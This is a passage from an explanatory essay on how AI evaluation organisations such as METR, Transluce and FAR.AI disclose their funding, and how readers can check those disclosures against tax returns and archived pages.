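removed. She thought our second finding was too favourable to A, and we publish her comments in full.

The statement starts with the money connected to A because the report is about A. It lists B separately because B would benefit from a harsh report. The evaluator also says what it doesn't know about its donors' shares, so readers won't assume there are none.

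The last two paragraphs address the problem in the Annals trial, where reviewers had the facts but no guidance. A reader can look more closely at the second finding, where the reviewer disagreed, and the third, where part of the evidence is missing.

A weaker statement might read "We take no money from A." It would be literally true, since A itself paid the evaluator no cash. But it would hide:

- the $2.5 million from A's employees, because they gave as individuals
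- the foundation's $4 million, because A doesn't control the foundation
- the free tokens, because they aren't money
- B's contract, because B is a different company
- A's right to remove material and to end access, because neither is a payment
- the research director's marriage and the author's old job

The weak version could do more harm than no statement. Without a statement, readers might wonder who paid, but this one could leave them thinking they know. It would also stay true if the employees doubled their gifts or A gained a veto over publication.

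In its real statement, METR similarly says that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", but the statement is much better because it also mentions the free tokens METR receives.

### Where statements belong

A permanent page on the organisation's website is the best place for the full accounts: every class of funder, the definitions, the conflict policy and the figures for past years. The organisation should date the page and keep old versions available, so that readers of an older report can find the figures that applied at the time. But few readers of a report will look for this page.

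Each report therefore needs its own statement, with at least the opening sentences in the summary, next to the main conclusion. Under its *Editorial standards and ethics* policy, the news site Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes its funding on a standing page and also adds a disclosure to any story that reports on one of its funders. The policy also bars reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse, but lets them cover its competitors if the article mentions the marriage.

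Many people see an evaluator's results only in a developer's system card, so the evaluator can ask in its contract for the developer to print the short statement there too. Transluce's rule on paid evaluations partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to disclose the payment, even when they use the results to satisfy a regulator.

Oral testimony is too short for definitions, and lawmakers may never read the written version. A witness can give the most important facts in two sentences before making any recommendation: "A did not pay us for this work. But about two-thirds of our revenue comes from A's employees and a foundation that owns shares in A, and a tenth comes from its competitor B." Financial television channels such as CNBC adopted a similar practice after the Enron scandal, requiring stock analysts to disclose their conflicts when they gave advice on air, according to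 Cain.

Witnesses shouldn't rely on official forms to disclose their funding. The US House of Representatives asks witnesses from outside government about federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not about grants from companies or foundations. An evaluator with 65% of its revenue connected to A could complete the House form correctly without mentioning A.

### How to check a statement

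Research on doctors shows why disclosures are worth checking. American law makes drug and device companies report their payments to doctors, so researchers can compare those payments with what the doctors declare. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* compared the two for 247 American doctors who had written studies of the surgical implant. Of the 149 who had received more than $100, only 28 (19%) declared a conflict, and 101 declared that they had none. Many of the undeclared sums were under $1,000, so some doctors may have forgotten them.

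Authors in other fields do better at disclosure. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined research on bowel disease and found that 77% of the 116 authors with relevant payments had disclosed them all.

AI has no comparable database of payments, so readers have to piece the information together:

1. Read the statement closely. Look for funders without amounts, percentages without a year, and undefined terms such as "AI company" or "independent". Check that the date is believable. Transformer's page gives 8 September 2025 as its last update, but it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted that November. Someone must have edited the page without changing the date.
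2. Find the tax return. American charities' returns are public, and ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer has many of them. The legal name may be unfamiliar: Transluce files as Clarity AI Research Inc. Compare total revenue with the amounts in the statement, and see how much came from gifts and how much from services. Schedule L lists certain loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, their relatives and companies they control, as ProPublica's *Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation* explains.
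3. Search the funders' own records. Grant databases and the returns of private foundations may give amounts that the recipient left out. Note how many years each grant covers.
4. Compare old versions. Preprint sites keep earlier drafts of papers, which is how readers could see that the FrontierMath paper had at first left out OpenAI. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine often has old copies of funding pages.
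5. Look up the authors and board members, including their previous employers.
6. Ask the organisation about anything that is still unclear, and treat a refusal to answer as information too.

### Checking METR

METR is a good organisation for trying this check because it has a detailed funding statement and a public tax return for 2024. The table compares the statement on METR's website with records discussed earlier and with the tax return, which ProPublica summarises in *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

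| METR's statement | Other records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donations fund METR, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office | Contributions were $13,603,035 of its $13,639,155 revenue in 2024, or 99.7%. Investments earned the other $36,120 | Consistent. The contract doesn't appear as service income that year |
| METR has not accepted funding from AI companies | It had no income from services in 2024. The summary doesn't name donors | Consistent with taking no fees, but a reader can't rule out a gift |
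| METR cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies | It seems to have adopted this ban in 2026. An earlier rule allowed such gifts up to half of its funding | The 2024 revenue could include employees' gifts |
| Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project | METR announced about $17 million in 2024, more than its whole revenue that year | At least $3.4 million must belong to other years |
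| It uses "significant free tokens" | No public total | Unknown |

METR's statement passes every check these records allow, but the checks are fairly weak. The return mainly shows that METR didn't depend on fees from the companies it assessed. It doesn't show how much came from any one donor, or even from the Audacious Project, whose share of 2024 revenue could have been anything from a small part to nearly all.

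The missing amounts matter more than the missing names. METR thanks at least a dozen organisations and pooled funds, but a reader can't tell which of them it could manage without. It also thanks four people by name without giving their employers. A reader can look up the employers, but would need to know where each person worked when they gave and whether they owned shares in an AI developer.

METR's donation page bans donations from "frontier AI company employees" but doesn't define the term, so readers can't tell whether the ban covers someone who left a developer last month. The page is also undated. Archived copies might show when the ban first appeared, which would narrow down the period when employees could still give.

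The return also contains facts that a funding statement would usually leave out. One of METR's unpaid directors in 2024 was Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, which allows up to 10% of its revenue to come from developers. This connection isn't a payment to METR or a sign of anything improper, but someone judging METR's independence from developers might want to know whether Gleave is still on the board and whether the board has a say in individual assessments.

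METR's net assets at the end of 2024 were $5,404,631, the same as its surplus for the year, so it seems to have started the year with no net assets. Several of its staff had also received pay from a related organisation. METR used to be part of the Alignment Research Center, so readers can look for earlier records under that name. At METR's 2024 rate of spending, the $5.4 million would have lasted about eight months if it was free to spend it all.

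All these figures are now old. Donors' commitments over six months of 2026 were more than five times METR's revenue for 2024, and the return for 2026 may not be public until late 2027. METR could save readers the wait by publishing percentages for each class of donor, as Transluce does.

### Two more uses for a tax return

A return can limit how much any one donor could have given, even when it hides their names. To show that it has broad public support, an American charity adds up the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of its total support. It leaves out governments and other publicly supported charities. According to Siviq, a website that copies tax data, this sum was $161,901 for Transluce in 2024. Total support was $6,904,945, so the 2% limit was $138,099, and

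$138,099 + $161,901 = $300,000

The round number strongly suggests that only one donor exceeded the limit, with a gift of $300,000. If several did, each must have given less. Either way, no company, individual or private foundation can have given Transluce more than $300,000 directly, about 4% of its revenue.

That still leaves more than $6.5 million in gifts unexplained. If none of it had come from governments or publicly supported charities, Transluce would have needed at least 48 more donors. It seems more likely that much of the money came through such charities, which include those that run donor-advised funds. An employee of a developer can give through such a fund, so the $300,000 ceiling doesn't limit what one employee could have directed to Transluce.

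Transluce's chief executive signed that return in November 2025, more than ten months after the end of the period it covered. Readers will be able to convert the 6% from OpenAI employees and the 32% from Anthropic employees into dollars using Transluce's return for 2025.

Tax returns can also show whether a cap on revenue actually constrains an organization. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* doesn't give the promised fraction of revenue from consulting for developers, but a copy of its ProPublica page on Longterm Wiki lets readers work out an upper limit. In 2024, contributions made up 95.7% of FAR.AI's $24.3 million revenue, so consulting and all other income came to about $1 million at most. Revenue from developers was therefore well below the 10% cap, unless they also made gifts.

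But FAR.AI spent only $8.6 million in 2024, perhaps because its recorded revenue included grants meant for later years. The cap would have allowed it to take $2.4 million from developers, equal to 28% of that year's spending. A reader checking a cap should therefore compare the developers' money with the organisation's spending as well as its revenue.
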